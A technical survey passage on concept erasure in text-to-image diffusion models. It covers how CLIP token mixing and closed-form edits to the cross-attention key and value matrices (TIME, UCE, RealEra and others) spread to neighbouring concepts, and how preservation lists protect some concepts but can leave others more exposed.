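|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | only itself |
| 1 | a | the start token and "a" |
| 2 | cat | "a cat" |
| 3 | and | "a cat and" |
| 4 | a | "a cat and a" |
| 5 | dog | "a cat and a dog" |
| 6 | end of text | the whole prompt |
| 7–76 | padding | the whole prompt, the end-of-text token and earlier padding |

CLIP's causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when "cat" comes before "dog" in a prompt, the vector for "dog" can contain information about the cat, but not the reverse. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the padding vectors also contain information from the prompt, because CLIP has no second mask to stop padding tokens from attending to it.

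Two prompts therefore have identical vectors up to the first word where they differ. In "a photo of an English springer" and "a photo of an English setter", "English" has the same vector because that vector depends only on the words up to that point. The start token has the same vector in every prompt, so an edit that changed its key or value would affect every image. Yu and colleagues found that this token carries no meaning but that the model cannot generate properly without it.

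Mixing also makes a word's embedding vary from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite this variation as one reason small losses remain even among the concepts they explicitly preserve.

CLIP was trained by comparing the end-of-text token's vector with the image, while the vectors for individual words had no such direct training. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) suggests that the comparison with images pushes the end-of-text vector to retain every important word in the prompt, both nouns and adjectives.

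### Tests of what each vector carries

Chen and colleagues tested the effects of mixing on 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", drawn from 17 animals. An object detector counted the animals in each image, and its results matched human labels 81% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both animals separately in only 12.25% of the images. It drew just the first animal in 46%, just the second in 20%, and a blend, such as a creature with features of both, in about 20%. When the researchers swapped the two names, the other animal appeared more often, so the difference came from word order.

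They then hid some of the vectors from the denoising network. When they hid the vectors for all five words, the network had only the start, end-of-text and padding vectors, but just 4% of the images contained neither animal. The advantage of the first animal also disappeared, with 33% of the images showing only the first animal and 42% only the second.

Hiding part of the prompt shows how strongly the word vectors affect the image. When "a cat and" was hidden, 82% of the images showed only the second animal and 3% showed only the first. When "and a dog" was hidden, 89% showed only the first. In both cases, the end-of-text and padding vectors still contained information about both animals, but the remaining animal's own vector usually overrode them.

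In another test, the researchers replaced the vector of the second animal with one from "a photo of a dog", where "dog" is also at position 5 but follows no other animal. The share of images with only the second animal rose from 20% to 30%, but the share with both fell from 12.25% to 7%, so the mixed vector also helps the model draw the two animals together.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings to make the two animals' vectors less alike. This cut the vectors' average similarity from 0.454 to 0.286, and the share of images with a blended animal fell from 21.5% to 17%. They link similar vectors to blending through the attention maps, where they say similar words activate overlapping parts of the image, but they describe this correlation inconsistently.

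These tests suggest how suppression could spread within a prompt, though none of them removes a concept. If an edit weakens the model's response to "cat", it may also weaken the part of the "dog" vector that came from "cat". The edit could then change how the model draws a dog when the prompt mentions both animals, even if it doesn't affect dogs when the prompt mentions only a dog.

Colours spread in the same way. Zhuang and colleagues encoded phrases such as "black sheep" and "blue apple" with and without the colour, then swapped vectors between the two versions. When they replaced only the object's vector with the one from the phrase without the colour, the colour stayed. When they replaced the end-of-text and padding vectors instead, the images were realistic but lacked the unusual colours. The spillover from "green broccoli" to "green handbag" may happen this way, since "green" affects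 every vector after it.

Neither study shows whether the end-of-text token or the padding carried this information, because both studies changed them together. Other evidence points to the end-of-text token. *STEDiff* (2026) found that a single end-of-text vector was enough to produce an image similar to the one from the full prompt. Yu and colleagues found that hiding some of the padding made a negligible difference, and that padding mattered less the further it was from the words.

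*Padding Tone* (2025) tested newer models with 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. It replaced selected vectors with ones from a prompt made up only of padding. In Stable Diffusion 2, the end-of-text vector alone gave a CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. Ordinary padding contributed almost nothing in Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. The study didn't include Stable Diffusion 1.4, so padding could matter more there.

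In FLUX, padding becomes important during generation, when joint attention writes information into it. *Padding Tone* let the padding develop normally and blocked the words at every layer. The resulting images had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to those from the full prompt, compared with 0.46 when the padding came from an empty prompt. The images made with normal padding shared visual features with the originals but often missed the main subject. Editing FLUX's prompt words may therefore leave some visual traces of a concept in the padding.

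### Which vector to edit

A developer who wants to remove a phrase must choose which of these vectors represents it. The published code for UCE uses only the last token of the target. Zhang and colleagues found that this works for names such as "Van Gogh" but fails when an earlier word carries most of the meaning. For "golf ball", with "sphere" as the replacement, the code edits "ball" but not "golf". The model then treats the prompt roughly as "golf sphere" and still draws golf balls. The classifier recognised a golf ball in 56% of images after the edit. The figure was 12% for cassette players after that class was removed, and 6% or less for each of the other eight classes.

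The causal mask helps explain the failure. The vector for "ball" contains some information about "golf", so the last token is a reasonable summary of the phrase. But the vector for "golf" comes first and contains nothing about "ball", so an edit built on "ball" may barely affect it.

Zhang and colleagues then changed UCE to edit every token in the phrase. Recognition of the target fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, and the average drop for other classes shrank from 20.8 points to 16.2. They report these figures for the golf ball, but the starting values match those for the cassette player in their main results. Either way, editing the wrong vector can miss the target and damage other classes unnecessarily.

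Editing every token creates a different problem when concepts share a word. "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray" begin with the same token, and its vector is identical for both men in prompts with the same opening words. Redirecting "Bill" to remove one man therefore also changes the other. Editing only the surname avoids this, and the surname's vector already carries information from "Bill", which helps to distinguish Bill Clinton from other Clintons. Editing only the last token is therefore sensible for names, although it works poorly for "golf ball". Words that come after the target also absorb traces of it, and MACE edits those words too.

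*MIST* (Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag, 2024) edits only with the end-of-text vector, so it doesn't have to choose among words. It aims to reduce bias rather than remove a concept, for instance by making "a nurse" less uniformly female or male. The paper argues that the effects of earlier methods spread because those methods change the response to every token in the prompt, so an edit to "CEO" can also change how the model draws teachers. UCE limits this with a list of concepts to preserve, which has 225 entries for professions, while MIST needs no such list. In one example from the paper, replacing just the end-of-text vector of "a woman" with that of "a woman with lipstick" added lipstick and otherwise kept the face the same.

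Let $c_s$ be the end-of-text vector for the original prompt, such as "a nurse", and $c_g$ the one for a guiding prompt, such as "a female nurse". MIST looks for a key or value matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\|W c_g - W c_s\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The first term pushes the model to treat the two prompts alike, and the second keeps the change small, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The first term equals $\|W(c_g - c_s)\|^2$, so it depends only on the difference between the vectors. Any component that all text embeddings share cancels out. This is a good reason to expect less spillover onto unrelated prompts, although it doesn't protect concepts that differ from the original in the same way.

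It is less clear whether the approach would work for removal. With "English springer" as the original prompt and "dog" as the guide, it would weaken the features that distinguish springers from dogs in general, some of which Clumber spaniels probably share. The vector for "springer" would also remain in the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' tests, word vectors overrode the end-of-text vector when the two conflicted, so editing only the end-of-text vector might leave much of the target in place.

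### When some spread is wanted

A removal that affects only the exact target is often too narrow. Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *RealEra*, used MACE to remove "airplane" and then prompted the model for an Antonov An-225 Mriya taking off from an airport. The model still drew an airplane, because the prompt described one without using the word. Similarly, the prompt "a still of Mission Impossible" can bring back Tom Cruise after he has been removed.

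RealEra therefore widens the removal on purpose. It starts from the target's embedding $e$ and adds a random shift $\eta$ of limited length. It keeps the shifted vector only if its similarity to the original lies within a chosen range:

$$\|\eta\| \le D_1, \qquad S_2 \le \cos(e, e + \eta) \le S_1$$

RealEra moves both the target and nearby vectors towards the replacement. Sending them all to exactly the same point harmed the model, so RealEra lets them land anywhere in a small region around the replacement. To limit the edit's spread, it also samples vectors further from the target and adds them to the preserved concepts. It uses both groups in a closed-form edit of $W_k$ and $W_v$, then trains an adapter.

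One weakness of this approach is that, according to distances measured by Xue and colleagues, a sphere around "dog" large enough to include "guide dog" also includes "cat" and "pig", so no radius can separate variants of "dog" from neighbouring concepts. Another is that random shifts in a 768-dimensional space are unlikely to point towards an actual word.

Xue and colleagues instead use a language model to generate two lists. For "dog", the first list contains variants that should disappear too, such as "puppy" and "Chihuahua", and the second contains neighbours that should stay, such as "cat" and "coyote". The language model also gives each entry a confidence score, which sets its weight in training. They tested their method, CRCE, on 20 objects, using variants and neighbours that they had held out of training. The table shows how often the concepts remained recognisable, in percent.

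| Method | Target | Variants | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.3 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| UCE | 1.3 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| MACE | 2.1 | 9.1 | 68.8 |
| RealEra | 48.9 | 72.6 | 77.2 |
| CRCE | 1.3 | 26.3 | 79.6 |

RealEra preserved the neighbours but often failed to remove even the target. Liu and colleagues, however, report that RealEra outperforms earlier methods at both removal and preservation. UCE also did far more damage here than in EraseBench, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the researchers configured each method. CRCE preserved almost all the neighbours but left more variants than MACE did.

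Word lists match ordinary meaning better than distances do, but the developer must still put each word on one list or the other. "Airport" fits neither list well, because the developer wants to keep the terminal but remove the aircraft.

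## Why editing the key and value matrices changes other concepts

Editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ to change one concept also changes every concept whose text embedding overlaps with that of the edited concept. A few lines of algebra give the exact size of these changes for the simplest closed-form edit, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which Orgad and colleagues used to make a model generate green dogs.

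### Solving for the edit

TIME starts from two prompts, such as "a dog" and "a green dog", and changes the key and value matrices so that the model responds to the shorter prompt as it used to respond to the longer one. It pairs each token in "a dog" with the same token in "a green dog" and drops the embedding of "green", which has no partner. The edit still transfers the colour because the text encoder has already mixed it into the embedding of "dog" in the longer prompt. To remove a concept, a developer can run the same calculation on a different pair, such as "springer" and "dog".

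Let $c$ be the target's embedding, $c^*$ the replacement's, and $W_0$ the original key or value matrix of one layer. The full method sums over all the tokens in the prompt, but one token is enough to show how it works. TIME looks for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\|Wc - W_0c^*\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W_0\|^2$$

The first term is the gap between the new output for the target and the original output for the replacement. The second term is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix entries, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the second term, infinitely many matrices would make the first term zero, and many of them would ruin the outputs for other prompts.

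At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$(Wc - W_0c^*)c^\top + \lambda(W - W_0) = 0$$

Write $\Delta W$ for the change $W - W_0$, and $r = W_0c^* - W_0c$ for the change in output that the developer wants. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

$$\Delta W\,(cc^\top + \lambda I) = r\,c^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $c$ by the matrix in brackets simply scales it by $\|c\|^2 + \lambda$, so the inverse of that matrix divides it by the same number. The solution is

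$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,c^\top}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}$$

The calculation needs no training and no images. Orgad and colleagues edited all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

### How much reaches another concept

To see what the edit does to any other embedding $p$, multiply it by $\Delta W$:

$$\Delta W p = r\,\frac{c \cdot p}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}$$

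Every embedding's output moves along the same line, the one set by $r$, and only the distance differs. Setting $p = c$ gives the target's own movement. Dividing one by the other shows how far $p$ moves relative to the target:

$$\frac{c \cdot p}{\|c\|^2}$$

If $p$ and $c$ have the same length, this is their cosine similarity.

If the embeddings have length 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target receives $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, of the wanted change. The other rows are calculated the same way.

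| Embedding | Cosine with the target | Share of the wanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Neighbouring concept | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Distant concept | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Editing a matrix to change its output for the target also changes its output for the neighbour, because the neighbour's embedding is the sum of 0.8 times the target's embedding and a remainder at right angles to it. The matrix acts on each part separately and adds the results, so the neighbour's output changes by 0.8 times as much as the target's. An edit could cancel this with an opposite change along the remainder. In this example, giving the target its full change and the neighbour none would take a matrix change about 1.7 times as large. TIME's objective doesn't favour this larger change, because it has no term for the neighbour and penalises large changes.

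There is another way to write the result. Call the share $s$. Since $r = W_0(c^* - c)$, the edited output for $p$ is

$$Wp = W_0\left(p + s\,(c^* - c)\right)$$

The edited matrix therefore maps $p$ to the output that the original matrix would produce for a slightly different embedding. This shift in the embedding is the same for keys and values and for all 16 layers, because neither $s$ nor $c^* - c$ depends on $W_0$. So although the developer edits the denoising network, the overlap between text embeddings alone determines which concepts the edit affects and how far it moves them.

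The springer's shift subtracts what distinguishes a springer from dogs in general. A Clumber spaniel with a cosine of 0.8 loses 73% of that difference, part of which, such as the long ears, presumably belongs to spaniels as a group. A church may also receive a shift, but it has no spaniel features to lose. Whether a concept has such features matters because removing one animal would pass on nearly half of the change to a typical other animal, given an average similarity of about 0.45 between animal words. If every shift of that size ruined a concept, removing any concept would ruin most of the model.

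The length of $r$ also depends on the replacement. With embeddings of length 1, the distance between target and replacement is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(c, c^*)}$, which is 0.63 at a cosine of 0.8 and 1.34 at a cosine of 0.1. Every other concept receives the same share in both cases, but the more distant replacement makes the shift about twice as long. This helps explain why closely related concepts were the best replacements in the tests by Bui and colleagues. But a synonym makes $r$ so short that the target hardly changes.

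### The dog and the cat

Overlap also produces the spread that a developer wants. TIME computes its edit to "a dog" without using "a puppy" or "a bulldog", and the edit reaches them only because their embeddings overlap with that of "dog". The same calculation applies to "cat", and the formula has no term that distinguishes a paraphrase from a neighbouring concept.

Orgad and colleagues built their test around this problem. Each entry has one pair of prompts for the edit, five related prompts that should change too, and five nearby prompts that should stay as they were. The entry for "a dog" and "a green dog" looks like this:

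| Should turn green | Should keep its usual colour |
|---|---|
| A puppy | A cat |
| An angry dog | A bunny |
| A bulldog | A hyena |
| A chihuahua | A fox |
| A pixel art of a dog | A wolf |

The researchers wrote 147 entries and kept the 104 whose altered version the unedited model could reliably draw when prompted. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and generated 24 images per test prompt. They then used CLIP to determine which of two descriptions, such as "a cat" and "a green cat", better matched each image.

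Efficacy is the share of images for the edited prompt that changed as intended, and generality is the same share for the related prompts. Specificity is the share of images for the nearby prompts that stayed the same. The last column shows the unedited model's results when the prompts that should change include the new attribute, which is the most an edit of this kind could achieve.

| | Unedited | TIME | Attribute in the prompt |
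|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

Generality rose by 57 points and specificity fell by 22, so the edit affected the related prompts more than the nearby ones. But it also changed roughly one in five images that should have stayed the same. This 2023 result was the first evidence that a closed-form edit to these matrices spreads to neighbouring concepts.

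This test is only indirect evidence about removal, because TIME added an attribute. A green cat is easy to spot, but removing a concept takes features away, so the damage to a neighbour may be harder to see. The prompts that should have stayed the same were all close to the edited one, so specificity doesn't show how far the change spreads.

### What λ controls

For a single target, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit but not how selective it is, because it appears only in the formula's denominator, which is the same for every embedding. With embeddings of length 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the target's share from 0.91 to 0.50 and the neighbour's from 0.73 to 0.40, so the neighbour still moves 0.8 times as far as the target.

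The edit's effect on the pictures can still become more selective, because a small shift may not visibly change them. Suppose an animal turns green only once it receives half of the intended change. At $\lambda = 0.1$, both the target and its neighbour turn green. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the target receives 0.56 and the neighbour 0.44, so only the target turns green. But these two amounts are close, and a concept that is harder to change may need more than half.

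Orgad and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100,000 on eight separate entries. These are some of the results for their final version of the method:

| λ | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Across this range, generality fell by half, while specificity improved by only nine points. Eight entries are too few to conclude much from any single row, but the trade-off is clearly poor. The researchers chose 0.1, which gave the best balance between the two scores.

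The table also shows that $\lambda$ hardly matters until it reaches the hundreds, probably because real embeddings are much longer than 1 and $\lambda$ only has an effect when it is comparable to $\|c\|^2$. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (Ding, Ding et al., 2023) found that CLIP's end-of-text vector has a nearly constant length of about 27 after the encoder's final projection. Cross-attention uses the vectors before that projection, so this figure is only a rough guide, but if their length is similar, $\|c\|^2$ is about 729. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the target then receives 99.99% of the intended change, and the neighbour with a cosine of 0.8 receives almost exactly 80%. TIME also adds rephrasings such as "a photo of a dog" to each edit, so $\lambda$ must be even larger to matter.

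Editing fewer matrices leads to a similar tradeoff between specificity and generality. When Orgad and colleagues edited only $W_v$ at $\lambda = 0.1$, specificity was 69.4% instead of 65.4%, but generality was 59.8% instead of 67.8%.

### Several edits at once

Each edit adds a shift to every overlapping embedding. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits to one model, with $\lambda$ set to 1,000, efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%, meaning that more than half of the images that should have stayed the same took on an unwanted attribute.

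They had the same problem with gender stereotypes. Only 4% of the original model's images of a CEO showed a woman, so they edited "a CEO" towards "a female CEO" and did the equivalent for 34 other professions. They tuned $\lambda$ separately for each profession, with values from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk". When they edited the professions one at a time, the average imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means that every image shows the same gender. With a single $\lambda$ and all the edits in one model, it fell only to 0.48.

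The edits interfered with each other. Editing the model to show software developers as women more often also made it show CEOs as women more often, and professions with the same stereotypical gender affected each other most. But the edits had little effect on prompts that stated a gender. After edits towards men, "a female [profession]" still produced women in 99.7% of images, compared with 100% before. Those embeddings must overlap heavily with the edited ones, so a large shift can leave the gender in the image unchanged when the prompt states it explicitly.

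### Adding a list of preserved concepts

Gandikota and colleagues trace the interference to TIME's penalty, which holds back changes in all directions equally. Editing doctors to be female might change teachers too, and the penalty can't protect teachers in particular. Their method, UCE, names the concepts that should stay the same. With $E$ for the set of embeddings to edit and $P$ for the preserved ones, it minimizes

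$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

where $v_i^*$ is the new output for target $c_i$. Setting the derivative to zero again gives a closed-form solution:

$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W_0c_jc_j^\top\right)\left(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in the two lists cover all 768 dimensions, and short lists don't. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial preserved vectors, one along each coordinate axis. Together these contribute a multiple of the identity matrix, which is TIME's penalty again. So in practice UCE keeps the general penalty and adds the list to it, and with an empty list it reduces to TIME. *Empty SPACE* writes the objective with both parts and gives each its own weight:

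$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2 + \lambda_2\|W - W_0\|^2$$

Gandikota and colleagues interpret the identity matrix as a stand-in for the embeddings of everything else in the model's vocabulary. This approximation is crude because text embeddings share a large common component, and the identity matrix penalizes changes along that direction no more than changes along any other. A penalty based on real embeddings would be larger for changes along the common direction, so the edit should affect unrelated prompts less.

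For a single target, Zhang and colleagues work out how far UCE moves another concept. Let $N$ be the matrix that UCE inverts. The change is $\Delta W = r\,c^\top N^{-1}$, and the movement of $p$ relative to the target is

$$\frac{c^\top N^{-1}p}{c^\top N^{-1}c}$$

With no preserved concepts, this is the earlier ratio, $c \cdot p / \|c\|^2$. Adding a concept to the preserved list changes $N$, and therefore how overlap is measured. In the earlier example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, adding the neighbour to the list lowers the target's share from 0.91 to 0.81 and the neighbour's from 0.73 to 0.14.

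The neighbouring concept still moves, even though the edit explicitly tries to preserve it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line minimizes the total error but doesn't have to pass through any particular point. UCE leaves a small error on the neighbour because doing so reduces a larger one on the target.

The same formula serves three purposes, which differ only in the new output $v^*$:

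| Purpose | New output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | $W_0c^*$, the output for a replacement | The artist Kelly McKernan becomes "art" |
| Moderating | $W_0c_0$, the output for an empty prompt | "Nudity" becomes an empty prompt |
| Debiasing | $W_0(c + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p)$ | "Doctor" gains a measured amount of each attribute |

In the last row, $a_1$ to $a_p$ are the embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female", and each $\alpha$ sets how much of the corresponding embedding to add. The right amounts differ between professions, so UCE generates test images, counts the attributes, adjusts the amounts and edits again until a profession is within five percentage points of the desired split. It then moves that profession to the preserved list, because edits to the remaining professions would otherwise disturb it.

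Debiasing keeps the original embedding and adds to it, so $r$ can be small. Erasing and moderating replace the embedding altogether.

### How well overlap predicts damage

The formula is exact for the outputs of $W_k$ and $W_v$, but those outputs then pass through softmax and the rest of the denoising network, so the damage to an image need not be proportional to the overlap. Tests by Saha and colleagues broadly fit the pattern. Concepts closer to the target in CLIP's text space tended to be damaged more. Removal also weakened as prompts added attributes to the target, which would follow from the formula if each attribute lowers the overlap.

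In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) removed "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used CLIP to test whether images of other concepts were still recognizable. After removal with UCE, related concepts kept on average 88.6% of their original recognition rate, and unrelated ones kept 99.3%. The results for related concepts varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

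They also tested RECE, which repeats UCE's closed-form edit on further embeddings that still produce the target. RECE removed the target from 99.4% of images, compared with 80.6% for UCE. However, related concepts kept only 56.1% of their recognition rate, while unrelated ones kept 93.5%. Judging by the formula, this is likely because each additional embedding has its own overlaps with other concepts.

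Wang and colleagues tested whether more overlap means more damage by measuring overlap inside the denoising network rather than between text embeddings. They recorded the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through generation for many prompts about each concept. Their overlap score is the share of the target concept's outputs that lie close to an output from a related concept. It was 0.27 for "castle" and 0.89 for "dog". When STEREO, a fine-tuning method built for thorough removal, removed "castle", related concepts kept 32% of their recognition rate, compared with only 2% when it removed "dog". The other three targets fell between these two, with related concepts keeping less of their recognition rate as the overlap score rose.

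The castle could have been a special case, since the other four targets were all animals. Wang and colleagues added "snake", "fish", "tree", "butterfly" and "car", with scores from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested them with four fine-tuning methods. On average, preservation still fell as the score rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%, so overlap accounts for a small part of the damage for these targets.

They also derive a lower limit on damage for any method, closed-form or not:

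$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, $\gamma$ is the average change in the layer's output for other concepts, $\kappa$ is the overlap, and $L$ measures how sensitive the images are to the layer's output. The inequality means that more thorough removal or greater overlap forces more change in the output for other concepts. The proof is weakest where it infers average damage from overlap. Other concepts can cover most of the target's region even if the target's region covers little of theirs, so the proof needs an additional regularity assumption. The inequality is therefore more convincing for close neighbours than for an average over everything a model can draw.

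Text overlap alone doesn't easily explain several results. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten ImageNet classes one at a time without preserving any concepts, which makes their method effectively TIME. Given how much unrelated CLIP embeddings overlap, the other nine classes should have shifted considerably. Yet their average accuracy was 78.2% before the edits and 79.8% after. Either the shifts were smaller than raw similarities suggest, or they did little harm because they removed nothing necessary for generating those classes.

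Zhang and colleagues tested UCE and found that the other nine classes lost nothing when "cat" replaced "English springer", but lost 15.1 points when "temple" replaced "church". This loss is surprising because a temple looks a lot like a church, so the shift should have been small, and none of the other nine classes is a building.

Overlap also cannot easily explain why suppressing one concept can affect another more than the reverse. The ratio $c \cdot p / \|c\|^2$ changes when the two concepts swap roles only if their embeddings differ in length. If the lengths are as uniform as Ding and colleagues found for the projected vectors, most of the asymmetry must have another cause.

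Removing a concept from FLUX can damage related concepts even without measurable overlap in the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found no overlap between related concepts in the output of FLUX's T5 encoder for any of the five targets they checked. But when they removed "dog", "cat" and "castle" with a version of ESD, related concepts kept only 36% to 41% of their recognition rate, while unrelated ones kept at least 95%. This doesn't contradict the formula, because ESD edits the model by training it instead of solving for the new weights. It suggests that concepts can also become entangled inside the denoising network.

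## Protecting chosen concepts, and what protection leaves exposed

A developer can protect a concept by putting it on the edit's preservation list. Under the right conditions, its keys and values stay exactly as they were. But the list protects particular embeddings, and an unlisted neighbour may get no benefit, or its keys and values may even change more than they would have without the list.

### When a list protects exactly

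In the earlier example, UCE still gave a neighbour on its list 14% of the wanted change. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about such leaks. Let $c$ be the target's embedding, let the columns of $C_P$ be the preserved embeddings, and let

$$N = cc^\top + C_PC_P^\top$$

Suppose that for some preserved embedding $p$ and some positive number $\tau$,

$$c^\top N^{-1}p \ge \tau\, c^\top N^{-1}c$$

Then

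$$\|\Delta W p\| \ge \tau\,\|\Delta W c\|$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5, for example, the edit moves the listed concept at least half as far as the target. This follows from the earlier formula for how far UCE moves another concept.

The theorem is correct, but often no listed concept can meet its condition. To see why, split $c$ into a combination of the preserved embeddings and a remainder $c_\perp$ at right angles to all of them. If the target and preserved embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, the remainder isn't zero. Multiplying it by $N$ gives

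$$N c_\perp = c\,(c^\top c_\perp) + C_PC_P^\top c_\perp = \|c_\perp\|^2\, c$$

because $c^\top c_\perp = \|c_\perp\|^2$ and $C_P^\top c_\perp = 0$. So $N^{-1}c = c_\perp/\|c_\perp\|^2$, and the least-squares edit is

$$\Delta W = r\,c^\top N^{-1} = \frac{r\,c_\perp^\top}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

where $r$ is again the wanted change in output. The target receives all of $r$, and every concept on the list receives nothing. Least squares without a regulariser (the penalty on the size of the weight change) therefore already protects the list exactly.

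A matrix that takes 768-dimensional embeddings can meet up to 768 independent requests exactly, just as a line can pass exactly through two points. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of UCE to a line that misses some of the points it is fitted to therefore need not apply when the list of requests is short. In that case, $N$ has no inverse and many matrices meet every request. The smallest change that does so is again the one above.

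Zhang and colleagues' own method, double projections, makes exact protection a rule. It allows only changes with $\Delta W C_P = 0$, which is a null-space constraint. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that cover every direction at right angles to the list, and let $x = U^\top c$. The method's update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,x^\top U^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

Since $Ux = c_\perp$ and $\|x\| = \|c_\perp\|$, this is the same matrix that least squares gives.

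Removing a single target can change the outputs of protected concepts only if the method has a regulariser, such as UCE's 768 artificial vectors, or if the target's embedding is a linear combination of the protected embeddings, so that $c_\perp$ is zero. In the second case, least squares has to compromise between removal and protection, while a null-space method can't change the target's output at all.

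*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that UCE's error on its list of protected concepts always stays above some positive bound. The proof assumes a regulariser, and even with one, the claim fails if every listed embedding is at right angles to the target, because the edit then doesn't move any of them. This exception hardly matters in practice because CLIP embeddings overlap so much.

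The other projection in the method's name concerns the replacement. Instead of naming one, a developer can give several safe concepts, and the method uses the combination of them that lies closest to the target:

$$c^* = S(S^\top S)^+S^\top c$$

The columns of $S$ are the safe embeddings, and the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which works even if some embeddings are redundant. A closer replacement generally means a smaller edit. This step is optional, and in their main experiments Zhang and colleagues gave their method and UCE the same single replacement.

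### What happens to unlisted concepts

An example with three dimensions shows what exact protection does to concepts outside the list. The target is $c = (1, 0, 0)$ and the listed neighbour is $p = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so

$$c_\perp = c - 0.8p = (0.36, -0.48, 0)$$

and dividing by its squared length, 0.36, gives $(1, -1.33, 0)$. The dot product of this vector with any embedding is the share of the wanted change that the embedding receives. The last column of the table adds a regulariser of 0.1.

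| Embedding | No list | Exact protection | List and regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Listed neighbour (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Unlisted (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Unlisted (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.15 |

All three neighbours are equally similar to the target, and without a list they would all move equally far. Exact protection doesn't help (0.8, 0, 0.6), which shares nothing with the listed neighbour except what both share with the target. It doubles the damage to (0.8, −0.6, 0). The edit protects the listed neighbour by adding a change along the second coordinate that cancels the original one. This concept has the opposite sign on that coordinate, so for it the two changes add together. If the second coordinate stood for size, protecting a large breed of dog would increase the damage to a small one.

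Other unlisted concepts benefit from the protection. The embedding (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) overlaps with the listed neighbour's distinctive part, so its share of the suppression falls from 0.80 to 0.32. Zhang and colleagues prove that any exact combination of listed embeddings gets full protection.

For embeddings of length 1, the largest share any concept can receive is $1/\|c_\perp\|$, which is 1.67 in this example. This maximum grows as the list accounts for more of the target. If only 4% of the target's squared length lies outside the list, some directions move five times as far as the target was meant to. A regulariser limits this, as the last column shows, but the target then receives only part of its change and the listed neighbour also moves. So UCE's leak has an advantage for unlisted concepts.

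We can't tell from the example how often real concepts are exposed this way. The best evidence comes from artists. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten artists with UCE, varied how many others they preserved, and measured the effect on 100 artists in neither group. When they preserved at least 500 artists, images in the styles of the 100 hardly changed. For artists, at least, preserving many names seems to protect many others too, presumably because their embeddings have much in common.

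After removing "cassette player" from FLUX, Zhang and colleagues also tested seven other ImageNet classes and found an average drop of 0.43 points with their method and 4.43 with UCE. The paper describes these classes as outside the list in one place and as part of it in another, so it is unclear whether the results are evidence about unlisted concepts.

### Why a longer list can backfire

Listing every concept for protection can make removal impossible. This happens in the three-dimensional example when we add the exposed concept to the list. The two listed embeddings then add up to (1.6, 0, 0), so the target is a combination of them and $c_\perp$ is zero.

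The same problem builds up gradually in 768 dimensions. The null space consists of the directions in which an edit can act without touching the list, and its dimension is

$$768 - \mathrm{rank}(C_P)$$

Each independent concept on the list uses up one dimension. When the list is long, methods keep enough room for the edit by letting it use directions in which the listed embeddings vary only a little. The listed concepts then move slightly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this movement is at most proportional to the largest singular value the method ignores, where a singular value measures how far the list extends in one direction. A small cutoff therefore limits the damage but leaves less room for removal.

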